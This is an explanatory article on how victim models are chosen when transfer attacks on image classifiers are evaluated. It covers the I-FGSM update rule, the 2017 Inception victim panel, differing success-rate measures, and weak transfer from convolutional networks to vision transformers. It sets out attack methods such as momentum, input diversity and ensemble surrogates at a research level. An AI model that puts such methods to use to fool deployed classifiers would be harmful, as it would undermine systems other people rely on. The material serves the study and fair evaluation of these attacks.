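# Choosing the victim models when transfer attacks on image classifiers are evaluated

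## What is a transfer attack, and why does the list of victims matter?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "sled dog". An attacker can often make it return the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the victim, the classifier under attack. They compute the change on another model that they have a copy of, and rely on the altered picture fooling the victim as well. Researchers measure such attacks by trying the altered pictures on several victim models they choose, and they usually publish an average success rate. The choice of models can change that average enough to change the conclusion.

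### The parts of an attack

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers mislabel these images far more often than images with ordinary noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

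The surrogate model (also called the "source" or "substitute") is the one the attacker holds and uses to compute the adversarial example. The victim model is the one on which the attacker tries the finished example. Many papers call it the "target model", which can be confusing because "target" also means the specific wrong label that a targeted attack aims for. The usual tests are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. The victim panel is the set of victims on which authors report an attack's results.

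*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) divides attacks on unseen models into transfer attacks and query attacks. In a query attack, the attacker sends the victim many images and uses its outputs to adjust the next one. A transfer attacker sends nothing until the example is finished and so gets no feedback. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, acknowledges that an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data relies partly on luck. The attacker's task is easier in most experiments, because the surrogate and victim have learned from the same data, typically ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

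The perturbation limit, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 16/255 lets the attacker change a value of 100 to anything from 84 to 116. Kurakin and colleagues used limits of 16/255 or less because people see such changes as slight noise or don't notice them. Many later papers use 16/255, and some use 8/255.

### From the surrogate to the victim

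The basic attack has the name I-FGSM, for iterative fast gradient sign method. It starts from a photograph *x* with the correct label *y* and a surrogate *f′*. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the surrogate gives the correct label a lower probability. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Engineers training a network use gradients to adjust its internal weights and bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

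$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\,x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f'(x_t), y))\,\}$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so a pixel value moves by the same small amount α whether its gradient is large or tiny. Clipping then pulls back any value more than ε from the original. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) take ten steps of 1.6/255 under a limit of 16/255 in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a survey and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. With these settings, a pixel value that moves the same way every time just reaches the limit. The attacker then gives the finished image to the victim, which runs one forward pass, the ordinary computation from image to label. The attack has transferred if the label is wrong.

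How often that happens depends on the victim, and victims fall into families. Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide small learned filters over the image. VGG stacks layers of these filters, Inception runs filters of several sizes side by side, and ResNet adds skip connections that carry a layer's input past it. ConvNeXt is a later convolutional design that borrows some principles from transformers. The vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another through a mechanism called attention. DeiT has a very similar design but learns partly from another model's outputs, and Swin limits attention to windows that shift from layer to layer. Models with the same design can still behave differently. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that ViT, DeiT and a third model with the same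 architecture performed quite differently as surrogates, presumably because their training differed.

Wang and colleagues ran I-FGSM on 1,000 images with a ResNet-50 surrogate, and 99.6% of the resulting images fooled the surrogate itself. The rates were 36.5%, 33.6% and 17.7% on three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, respectively). They ranged from 7.5% to 15.7% on four models that Wang and colleagues class as vision transformers.

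Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explain this kind of drop as overfitting. Each step greedily follows the surrogate's gradient, and the image ends up somewhere that is bad for the surrogate in particular. Their own remedy, momentum, adds up the gradients from earlier steps and moves along the running total. With Inception-v3 as surrogate it raised success on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. Later attacks pursue the same end by other means:

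- Random input transformations resize, pad, shift or mix the image before each gradient calculation, so that the perturbation depends less on one exact view of the picture.
- Changed backpropagation alters the layer-by-layer calculation of the gradient, for instance by giving more weight to what flows through skip connections.
- Trained generators are separate networks that learn, with the surrogate as judge, to produce the perturbation directly.

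### What the average estimates

Authors who test on *m* victims usually condense the results into one headline figure, the mean over victims *j* of the success rate *S* on victim *j*:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j$$

As a description of those *m* models the figure is unobjectionable. Readers generally want something else from it, an idea of how the attack would do on models that nobody tested. Suppose the wider population of classifiers falls into families. Family *k* makes up a share *w* of the population and a share *p* of the panel, and the attack succeeds on it at an average rate *s*. If the panel's members are typical of their families, the panel average misses the population average by

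$$\sum_k (p_k - w_k)\,s_k$$

This error is sure to be zero if the panel has the same mix of families as the population, or if the attack works equally well on every family. The second condition does not hold for I-FGSM, which in the results above averages 29.3% on the three convolutional victims and 12.3% on the four transformers. If the population were split evenly between the two kinds, the correct figure would be about 20.8%, and a panel of only convolutional networks would overstate it by about 40 per cent.

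Drawing victims at random from the population would help estimate how often an attack succeeds on models outside the panel, but researchers tend to pick popular models or those that earlier papers used, most often a set of Inception networks that Dong and colleagues were already using in 2017. Adding more images, or more victims of the kind already in the panel, does not help. A thousand images are already enough to estimate the success rate on any one victim to within about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error), but they give no information about victims outside the panel.

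The average success rate also depends on which models it includes. For I-FGSM, Wang and colleagues report an average of 27.7% over thirteen models, five of them defended against attack. One of the thirteen is the surrogate, on which the attack succeeds 99.6% of the time. Without the surrogate, the average falls to 21.7%.

### Three claims, three panels

A transfer claim is a claim that an attack works, or works better than another attack, on models that were not used to build it. There are at least three kinds of transfer claim, and a set of victim models that supports one kind may be nearly useless for another.

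Most papers on new attacks claim that one attack beats another. A panel of victims used to test this claim need not mirror the models in real use. If one attack does better on every victim in a broad panel, it wins however the victims are weighted. But if each attack does better on some victims, the winner depends on the make-up of the panel. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) found pairs of attacks whose order reverses when the type of victim changes. A comparison therefore needs victims of many kinds and a separate success rate for each.

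The claim that deployed models are at risk is about an absolute rate, which depends directly on which victims are tested. Li and colleagues argue that an engineer may deploy any of the available designs, so an attacker has to expect all of them. They therefore tested on convolutional networks, transformers and a model that is neither. The tests should also include whatever surrounds the model in use. Deployed classifiers commonly resize and crop a picture before labelling it, but many experiments leave this step out. When Li and colleagues included it, the victims' average accuracy on one set of I-FGSM examples rose from 86.16% to 87.79%, a small gain for the defender that doesn't show up in the usual test. Much less evidence is needed to show only that a deployed model can be fooled. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, viewed them through a phone camera and fooled a demonstration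 app whose model they had not used to build the attack. One such case proves that these attacks are possible, but doesn't show how common they are.

The most ambitious claim, that an attack finds flaws common to all models, dates back to the discovery of transfer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that networks with different numbers of layers, different initial weights or even separate training data mislabelled many of the same adversarial examples, and called such examples "somewhat universal". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that networks share these weaknesses because the training methods of the time made them all resemble the same simple linear classifier, but added that this did not explain every shared mistake.

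A claim about all models calls for victims as unlike the surrogate as possible, and an average is the wrong summary of them, since a high mean is compatible with one model on which the attack nearly always fails. Yu and colleagues therefore also counted the images that fooled all 18 of their victims. A basic iterative attack from ResNet-50 managed this with 0.10% of its images, or five out of 5,000. The best result in their benchmark, from a ViT surrogate with random resizing and padding, was 5.56%. (Their abstract says that no single adversarial example transfers to all popular models, which is slightly stronger than their own table allows.)

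Even success on every victim would not quite prove that the models share a flaw. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a perturbation of 16/255 can spoil the picture, so that many models fail without having any weakness in common. They prefer a limit of 4/255, or targeted attacks, in which general damage is unlikely to produce the one label the attacker wants. This objection seems right for the claim about common flaws, and no choice of victims can answer it.

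### Success rates that measure different things

Papers compute an attack's success rate on a single victim in different ways. Yu and colleagues take only the adversarial examples that fooled the surrogate and report the share that also fool the victim. Wang, Ge and colleagues count every adversarial image that the victim mislabels, including any it would have mislabelled anyway. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of programs that spot manipulated pictures, excludes those earlier errors by dividing by the number of images that the victim got right before the attack. Zheng and colleagues define transfer by whether the victim's label changes between the clean image and the attacked one. Li and colleagues report the victim's remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. They say they chose accuracy because it makes it easier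 to add new victims later, and they use only images that all their victims label correctly before the attack.

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. A surrogate labels 1,000 photographs correctly, and the attack makes it mislabel 800 of them. The victim mislabels 200 of the 1,000 before the attack and 380 after it, made up of the same 200 and 180 new ones. The surrogate also mislabels 340 of those 380 after the attack. On 60 of the original 200, the attack changes the victim's label from one wrong label to another.

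| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: share of the examples that fooled the surrogate | 340 / 800 | 42.5% |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues: all mislabelled adversarial images | 380 / 1,000 | 38.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues: images whose label changed | 240 / 1,000 | 24.0% |
| *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*: share of the images the victim had right | 180 / 800 | 22.5% |
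| Li and colleagues: accuracy on the images the victim had right (lower is stronger) | 620 / 800 | 77.5% |

Papers that report accuracy can differ in which images they use to measure it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports the victims' accuracy, but on 2,000 images drawn uniformly from ImageNet, two per class, so mistakes that a victim would make without the attack make the attack look more effective.

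A victim's ordinary errors can account for much of an attack's published success rate. One defended victim in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues is a network trained on adversarial examples. I-FGSM scores 39.7% on it, compared with 36.5% on undefended VGG-16. But *Fast is better than free* (2020), the source of this defence, reports accuracies of 60.90% and 55.45% on ordinary ImageNet pictures for its two versions of the network, so they mislabel 39% to 45% of pictures without any attack. The benchmark's 1,000 images may be somewhat easier or harder than ImageNet as a whole, but most of that 39.7% is probably ordinary error. The small spread between attacks also suggests this. Across the benchmark's gradient-based attacks, success ranges only from 39.7% to 49.7% on this network, compared with 36.5% to 95.3% on VGG-16.

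Comparisons are therefore safest between attacks on the same victim in the same paper. Results from different papers can differ even when the set-ups look alike. At a limit of 16/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate, Wang, Ge and colleagues report 17.7% for I-FGSM on Inception-v3, while Yu and colleagues report 12.2% for a close relative of that attack with more steps. On VGG-16, Wang, Ge and colleagues report the lower figure, 36.5% compared with 40.9%, so no single correction factor would reconcile the two papers. The surrogates may also differ. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that a widely used software library has updated its ResNet weights to versions that resist attack better, so the name "ResNet-50" alone does not identify the network used.

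## Where did the Inception panel come from, and why is it still used?

The usual victim panel has seven models. Four were trained normally: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 (an Inception design with skip connections) and ResNet-v2-101, a ResNet with 101 layers. The other three were trained with ensemble adversarial training, a defence from 2017, and papers call them Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. Only ResNet-v2-101 contains no Inception blocks. These are the models that a small circle of researchers had available in 2017, when the research group Google Brain ran a competition on adversarial examples, and nobody appears to have picked them as a sample of the classifiers in use.

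### Transfer between near relatives

Researchers began measuring transfer on Inception networks slightly before the competition. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) wanted to train a large ImageNet classifier to resist attack and to find out which kinds of attack transfer from one network to another. They tested transfer on four networks. Two were copies of Inception-v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The third was Inception-v3 with a different activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input), and the fourth was Inception-v4.

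This was a sensible choice for their purpose of comparing attack procedures. They stated that they tested transfer between "relatively similar models" and left transfer between different types of model to others. They computed examples on one copy of Inception-v3, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and counted how many of those that fooled it also fooled a second copy, and how many fooled Inception-v4. With the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the whole limit in a single step, 56% of these examples fooled the second copy and 47% fooled Inception-v4. With I-FGSM, the figures were 46% and 33%. With an iterative attack that pushes the picture towards the label to which the first copy gives the lowest probability, they were 13% and 9%. Even moving from a second copy to the next version of the same design lowered the transfer rate by 4 to 13 percentage points.

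Adversarial training made Kurakin and colleagues' Inception-v3 more resistant to single-step attacks computed on the network itself, raising its accuracy on one such attack from 29.5% to 73.9%. Against the iterative version of that attack, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%. But iterative examples transferred poorly, so Kurakin and colleagues concluded that they would be of little use to an attacker without access to the network. The three defended members of the panel come from a follow-up to this work, which still relied partly on the same reasoning.

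### How ensemble adversarial training works

In ordinary adversarial training, the engineer repeatedly computes adversarial examples against the current network and trains it on them with their correct labels. Kurakin and colleagues computed these examples with a single gradient step. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that a network can do well in this training either because it has become robust or because its loss curves so sharply around each picture that a single gradient no longer points towards a damaging change. In the second case, the training examples are weak and easy to label.

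When Tramèr and colleagues computed a single-step attack on the adversarially trained Inception-v3 itself, the network mislabelled 26.6% of the pictures. When they computed the same attack on an undefended Inception-v4 and transferred it, the error was 36.3%, so an attacker with no access to the defended network did better than one with full access. Taking a small random step before calculating the gradient raised the error of the direct attack to 64.8%, because the step was enough to leave the region around each picture where the loss is sharply curved.

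Their remedy was to take some of the examples from other networks:

1. The engineer collects one or more networks that have already finished training and freezes their weights.
2. For each batch of training pictures, a random draw selects either the network in training or one of the frozen ones.
3. The engineer computes single-step adversarial examples on the selected network and puts them in place of half the pictures in the batch.
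4. The network in training learns from the mixed batch. The frozen networks stay as they are.

The new network can't weaken the frozen networks' examples by changing what it learns, so it can do well on them only by labeling them correctly. These examples are also the kind of image a transfer attacker would send. The number after "ens" in a model's name is the number of networks used to compute the examples, so Inc-v3ens3 learned from examples computed on itself and two frozen networks.

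Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the trained models with images crafted on three networks that had supplied no training examples: Inception-v4, ResNet-v2-101 and an older 50-layer ResNet. They used these networks one at a time and all together, for a total of 20 attacks, with a perturbation limit of 16/256.

| Network | Frozen suppliers of examples | Error on ordinary pictures | Error under the most successful transferred attack |
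|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary training | none | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception-v3, trained on its own examples | none | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inc-v3ens3 | Inception-v3, ResNet-v2-50 | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | Inception-v3, ResNet-v2-50, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 24.2% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary training | none | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on its own examples | none | 19.8% | 34.5% |
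| IncRes-v2ens | Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.2% | 27.0% |

The defence worked against the attacks of the time. The best of the 20 attacks raised IncRes-v2ens's error only about seven percentage points above its error on unmodified images. Inc-v3ens4 gained almost nothing from its third frozen network, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from training on adversarial examples from other networks, rather than from the variety of those examples.

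All seven models in the customary panel were used in this one experiment. Three were the networks under test, Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 were frozen models that supplied adversarial examples for training, and Inception-v4 and ResNet-v2-101 were surrogates not used in training. An attack computed on Inception-v3 and tried on Inc-v3ens3 in a later paper therefore targets a victim trained on examples from the same architecture, and quite possibly from the same public weights.

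Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their results. Iterative attacks and random-start attacks computed on the defended networks themselves succeeded about as often as before. They gave a mathematical bound on the error under future transfer attacks, but it applies only if the new attack is not "much stronger", on average, than the ones used in training. They did not test attacks that query the victim or use trained generators. The most successful transferred attacks in their tests were single-step ones, because the iterative attacks available to them transferred badly. Their results therefore did not cover iterative attacks that transfer well, and one such attack appeared within months.

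### The competition

The competition, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), ran from July to October 2017 as part of NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Teams submitted either attack programs or defended classifiers. Each attack had 500 seconds to alter a batch of 100 pictures and could not query any defence. The limit on how much each pixel value could change was drawn at random for each batch from 4, 8, 12 or 16 (out of 255). The organisers then ran the altered pictures through every defence and scored each attack by the share of cases in which it caused an error. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks and 107 defences.

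The organisers wanted images that no entrant could already have tuned a method to, so they collected ones that had never been part of a public dataset, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Entrants received 1,000 for development, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret until the final scoring.

The 1,000 development images became a standard test set, usually called "NIPS'17" or "ImageNet-compatible". Papers use them at 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the Inception networks. Their origin has become unclear in later work. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (Wan, Deng and Wang, 2025), for example, describes them as a random draw from ImageNet. The images were collected because nobody could have tuned to them, but they have now been public for nine years.

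The competition's images are also easy to classify, especially for the panel's models. Tramèr and colleagues say the organisers intended this, and report that IncRes-v2ens labelled 97.9% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 79.8% on ImageNet. Wan and colleagues report no errors for the plain Inception-ResNet-v2 on the unaltered images. That would be expected if this network had supplied the original labels, but the organisers say only that the labels came from a pretrained classifier.

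IncRes-v2ens was one of the organisers' baseline defences from the start of the competition, and two of its creators, Kurakin and Goodfellow, were among the organisers. In the first development round it ranked first of 70 entries, labelling 95.3% of the attacked pictures correctly. Its creators then published its weights, in a file whose name carries the date 18 August 2017. From then on entrants could compute attacks on it directly, and in the final round its score fell to 77.3% overall and 1.9% against the most effective attack. Most of the final defences were nevertheless built on it. The second-placed team, for example, added random resizing and padding in front of it and reached 92.4%. These networks were a reasonable choice of victim models in late 2017, since they were public and most competitors already had them running.

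The Tsinghua University team of Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks with the momentum attack. Their untargeted entry computed its gradients on eight networks at once. Seven of them are the customary panel, and the eighth is an Inception-v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples generated against that same network. It got a quarter of the weight of each of the others. (The competition report lists ResNet-v2-101 in this entry, while Dong and colleagues' own paper lists ResNet-v2-152.) The judges had scored the attack on more than a hundred defences from independent teams, but later papers took their victim panel from the networks on which the winners had computed it.

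### A table with seven columns

In their paper on the method, Dong and colleagues laid out their results in the way that became standard. Each of the four ordinarily trained networks serves as the surrogate for one block of rows, with one row per attack. Seven columns give the success rates on the seven networks, so readers see the surrogate's own result next to the transferred ones. The experiments used 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set that all seven networks label correctly, a perturbation limit of 16, ten steps and a momentum factor of 1.0.

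Dong and colleagues had good reason at the time to include the three defended networks, which they described as the most robust ImageNet models they knew of, because they wanted to show that even these could be fooled. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, I-FGSM succeeded on 7.5%, 6.4% and 4.1% of the images against Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. Adding momentum roughly doubled these rates to 15.1%, 15.2% and 7.8%, and attacks computed on several networks together did considerably better. These results contradicted the older assumption that iterative attacks are harmless to a victim the attacker cannot inspect.

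Others quickly adopted these victim models, beginning with people from the same competition. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) included the whole team that had come second in the defence track. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, they turned that team's defence, random resizing and padding, into an attack and tested it on the same seven networks as Dong and colleagues, including the 152-layer ResNet. But they used 5,000 pictures and a perturbation limit of 15, and took their step size and number of steps from Kurakin's earlier work.

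*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) gives the panel in its now usual form, which includes the 101-layer ResNet. Lin and colleagues say they follow Dong and colleagues' settings, but they print 16 steps of size 1.6 where the original has ten. This is probably a misprint, because 16 such steps would go well past the limit of 16, and their own formula for the step size also gives ten. They added a second group of victims with other defences, half of which are the three top-placed defences from the competition.

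### The panel in 2025

There seems to be no published count of how many recent papers rely on this panel. Two papers from 2025 show that it is still used, but they aren't enough to establish how common it is.

Wan and colleagues use the panel's seven networks, the 1,000 competition images, a perturbation limit of 16, ten steps and a momentum factor of 1.0. They call the four undefended networks "widely used" and the three defended ones "widely recognized", and give no further reason for choosing them. They propose transposing a finished adversarial image, swapping its rows and columns, before it goes to the victim. This raises the success of seven existing attacks by 83% on average, but much of the gain has little to do with the adversarial perturbation, since transposing a clean image alone fools the seven networks between 43.2% and 54.6% of the time.

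Another of their findings shows why a result from one panel is hard to interpret. Rotating the attacked image by one degree improved the success rate in 84% of their comparisons on the competition images, but brought no improvement on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures on which they tested four other networks. Both the pictures and the victims differ between the two experiments, so the results don't show which one matters. Picture size is a likely explanation, since one degree moves the edge of a 299-pixel image by two or three pixels and the edge of a 32-pixel image by less than a third of a pixel. Testing the same 299-pixel images on other victims would have shown whether the effect depends on the seven networks.

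*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the old panel inside a much larger one. It also uses the competition images, a limit of 16 and ten steps. Its victims still include the three undefended Inception networks and the ensemble-trained ones. (The paper lists an "Inc-v4ens" and cites Tramèr and colleagues, who trained no such network. This is presumably an error for Inc-v3ens4, which appears in a figure caption.) The paper adds other convolutional networks, vision transformers, classifiers that use neither convolution nor attention, nine further defences and a commercial image-recognition service from Baidu. The nine defences include the competition's three best, which were by then eight years old.

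### The case for keeping it

The best argument for the panel is that it lets a reader follow one measurement over many years, and no newer panel has a record that long. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, Dong and colleagues fooled IncRes-v2ens with 7.8% of their images in 2017. Zhang and colleagues reach 50.9% with the same surrogate, victim and limit, a rise of 43 points that is too large to come only from differences in set-up.

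Smaller differences between papers are less reliable. The two papers from 2025 both test an attack that uses five trial steps to initialize its momentum, with the same 1,000 images, the same limit and Inception-v3 as surrogate. Wan and colleagues report 52.6% on Inception-v4 and 50.7% on Inception-ResNet-v2, while Zhang and colleagues report 66.4% and 64.3%. These gaps are larger than many of the improvements reported for new attacks.

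Older results have the same problem. The table below compares two sets of results for random resizing with momentum, computed on Inception-v3. The attack's inventors reported one set in 2018, and Wan and colleagues got the other when they reran it.

| Victim | Xie and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 63.9% | 65.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 59.4% | 57.8% |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 14.3% | 27.1% |
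| Inc-v3ens4 | 14.0% | 27.4% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 7.0% | 13.7% |

The two papers report similar figures for the undefended victims, but the newer figures are about twice as high for the defended ones. Some of that difference comes from images the models mislabel even without an attack. Xie and colleagues used only pictures that all seven networks label correctly, while Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 mislabel 6.1% and 8.2% of the clean competition images. Subtracting these errors still leaves a clear difference. An author who copied the 2018 figures as a baseline would make a new attack look much better against defended models than it is. Wan and colleagues avoided this by rerunning all seven of their baselines, as any careful author has to. But an author who reruns the baselines no longer depends on the old tables and could use any victims.

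The undefended models also leave less room to measure improvement. In Wan and colleagues' reruns, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, using Inception-v3 as the source model, succeeds 94.2% of the time on Inception-v4 and 91.2% on Inception-ResNet-v2. A better attack can therefore gain at most 5.8 points on the first and 8.8 on the second. On CIFAR-10, they lowered the perturbation limit because success rates were too close to 100% to compare methods, but they kept the customary limit of 16 on the competition images.

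The Inception panel is convenient to use because its weights are public. Hugging Face's *Ensemble Adversarial Inception ResNet v2* page shows how to load IncRes-v2ens, ported from the original TensorFlow files, with one line of code. The old attack code is harder to run. Wan and colleagues had to build TensorFlow 1.15, released in 2019, from source to run the published versions of some baselines.

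These reasons justify reporting results on the seven networks so that papers can be compared, but they don't make the networks relevant to present-day classifiers. The panel contains no vision transformer, and its defended members predate the stronger adversarial training used in modern robust models. Even a long record of successful attacks on a 2017 network is weak evidence about how attacks will perform on a 2026 one.

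Using the panel on its own saves little computation, because making the adversarial examples takes up nearly all the computing in such an experiment. Zhang and colleagues' attack takes ten steps, with 20 samples per step and four gradient calculations per sample, which makes 800 gradient calculations per picture. Testing the finished picture on one more victim takes a single forward pass. An author who wants continuity can therefore keep the seven old victims and add seven new ones with very little extra computation.

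## Do results on convolutional victims carry over to vision transformers?

Results on convolutional victims do not carry over to vision transformers for most attacks. An attack that fools a convolutional network on 80% of images may fool a plain vision transformer on fewer than 10%. The strongest recent attack has nearly closed this gap, and some transformers were already no harder to fool than some convolutional networks. The usual panel of seven victim models contains no transformer, so testing on it overstates the success of some attacks far more than that of others.

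### The first measurements

Researchers began measuring transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers (ViTs) in 2021, soon after ViTs started to match convolutional networks on ImageNet. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) compared seven ImageNet classifiers: three ViTs, two ordinary ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets pretrained, like the ViTs, on a much larger image collection. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both models label correctly, ran three attacks on one model with a perturbation limit of about 16/255, and kept the highest of the three success rates on the other model.

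Adversarial examples computed on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 86.7% of the time and ViT-B/16 23.8% of the time. (In "ViT-B/16", the B gives the model's size and the 16 gives the width of a patch in pixels.) Those computed on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 44.0% of the time. The paper's text contradicts its table caption about which models are the surrogates, but the results it discusses fit only the caption.

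The ViTs were not robust in general. When Mahmood and colleagues computed an iterative attack on ViT-B/16 itself, its accuracy fell to zero. So perturbations that fool it exist within the limit, but attacks computed on a ResNet mostly fail to find them. Many perturbations even fool both kinds of model. Mahmood and colleagues built a defence that picks a ViT or a BiT model at random for each image, then broke it 91.8% of the time with an attack that blends the two models' gradients. Because the choice is random, a rate that high requires at least about 84% of the perturbed images to fool both models.

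Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, attributed the poor transfer from transformers to the attacks. Each block of a transformer updates a "class token", a list of numbers that the final layer turns into a label. The usual attack uses only the token from the last block. Naseer and colleagues applied the final layer to the token from every block and attacked all the resulting labels together. With the momentum attack run on the largest DeiT, this raised the success rate against ResNet-152 from 44.7% to 54.3%. Adding a small module to each block, and training it briefly so that the early tokens suited the final layer, raised the rate to 70.2%.

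This is good evidence that weak transfer out of transformers owed much to the attack. It leaves open why attacks on convolutional networks fail against transformers, and there Naseer and colleagues' baselines are more mixed than the usual account suggests. With VGG-19 as surrogate, the momentum attack fooled ResNet-152 47.0% of the time and the large ViT-L 12.8%. But it fooled T2T-7, a small transformer that merges neighbouring patches in stages, 47.7% of the time. (The rows for two other attacks on VGG-19 share six of their nine figures to the second decimal, presumably through a copying error. The momentum row has no such duplicates.)

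### Eighteen victims of four kinds

Yu and colleagues made the broadest early comparison, running 12 attacks and testing the results on 18 victims. Seven of the victims also served as surrogates: four convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) and three transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT-B/16 and Swin-B). Six of the attacks work on any surrogate. The other six depend on particular network features, such as skip connections, so Yu and colleagues ran them only on some surrogates.

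The 18 victims are the four convolutional networks, seven transformers, four spiking networks and three dynamic networks. A spiking network sends signals as discrete pulses over time, and the four here were converted from ordinary convolutional networks. A dynamic network varies its computation with the image. Those in this study first classify a shrunken copy of the image and, if the result is uncertain, process small crops from the full-size version.

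Yu and colleagues used 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set that all seven surrogates label correctly, so ordinary mistakes cannot explain any difference between those seven models when they are the victims. The perturbation limit was 16/255, and the basic iterative attack took 40 steps of 2/255.

The table shows some of their results. "Input diversity" is the random resizing and padding attack of Xie and colleagues, and "skip gradient" is the attack that gives more weight to gradients through skip connections.

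| Victim | Basic attack from ResNet-50 | Input diversity from ResNet-50 | Skip gradient from ResNet-50 | Input diversity from ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.9% | 76.3% | 85.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50 | surrogate | surrogate | surrogate | 36.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.0% | 85.4% | 84.6% | 38.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 12.2% | 43.5% | 42.5% | 31.8% |
| DeiT-T/16 (small) | 8.2% | 18.9% | 30.3% | 53.1% |
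| DeiT-B/16 | 2.4% | 7.1% | 12.4% | 63.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.3% | 7.1% | 13.4% | surrogate |
| ViT-L/16 (large) | 1.0% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 78.6% |
| Swin-B | 2.9% | 8.8% | 14.6% | 53.4% |
| Spiking VGG-16 | 44.1% | 68.5% | 73.8% | 50.7% |
| Dynamic ResNet-50 | 7.7% | 16.9% | 19.2% | 19.8% |

From ResNet-50, input diversity averages 68.4% on the other three convolutional networks and 9.5% on the seven transformers. Using the convolutional average to estimate transfer to the transformers would overstate it by a factor of about seven.

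The gap is much smaller in the other direction. With input diversity, 7.1% of examples made on ResNet-50 transfer to ViT-B/16, while 36.7% of those made on ViT-B/16 transfer to ResNet-50. The choice of victims therefore also affects which surrogate looks best. If all the victims are convolutional, ResNet-50 is clearly the better of these two surrogates, but ViT-B/16 is far better against other transformers, and about 37% of its examples still transfer to convolutional networks.

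The dynamic network does not fit a simple division between convolution and attention. It is built from ResNet-50 parts, yet attacks computed on ResNet-50 fool it about as rarely as they fool the smallest DeiT. The shrunken first copy probably explains much of this, since shrinking an image blurs a fine perturbation. Yu and colleagues also report these victims at the setting where most attacks do worst, which partly accounts for the low figures.

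### The gap narrows for the strongest attacks

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers far more attacks but a smaller range of victims. The attacks again use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, on the 1,000 images from the 2017 competition, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The panel consists of the surrogate, five defences, three convolutional networks and four transformer-type models (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

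The following table sets the convolutional victims, without the surrogate, against the four transformer-type ones. The means are calculated from the benchmark's separate columns.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Mean of three convolutional networks | Mean of four transformer-type models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Momentum I-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
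| Patch-wise (PI-FGSM) | 74.9% | 16.3% | 64.0% | 19.8% |
| Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 70.8% | 31.9% | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 59.8% | 96.9% | 70.5% |
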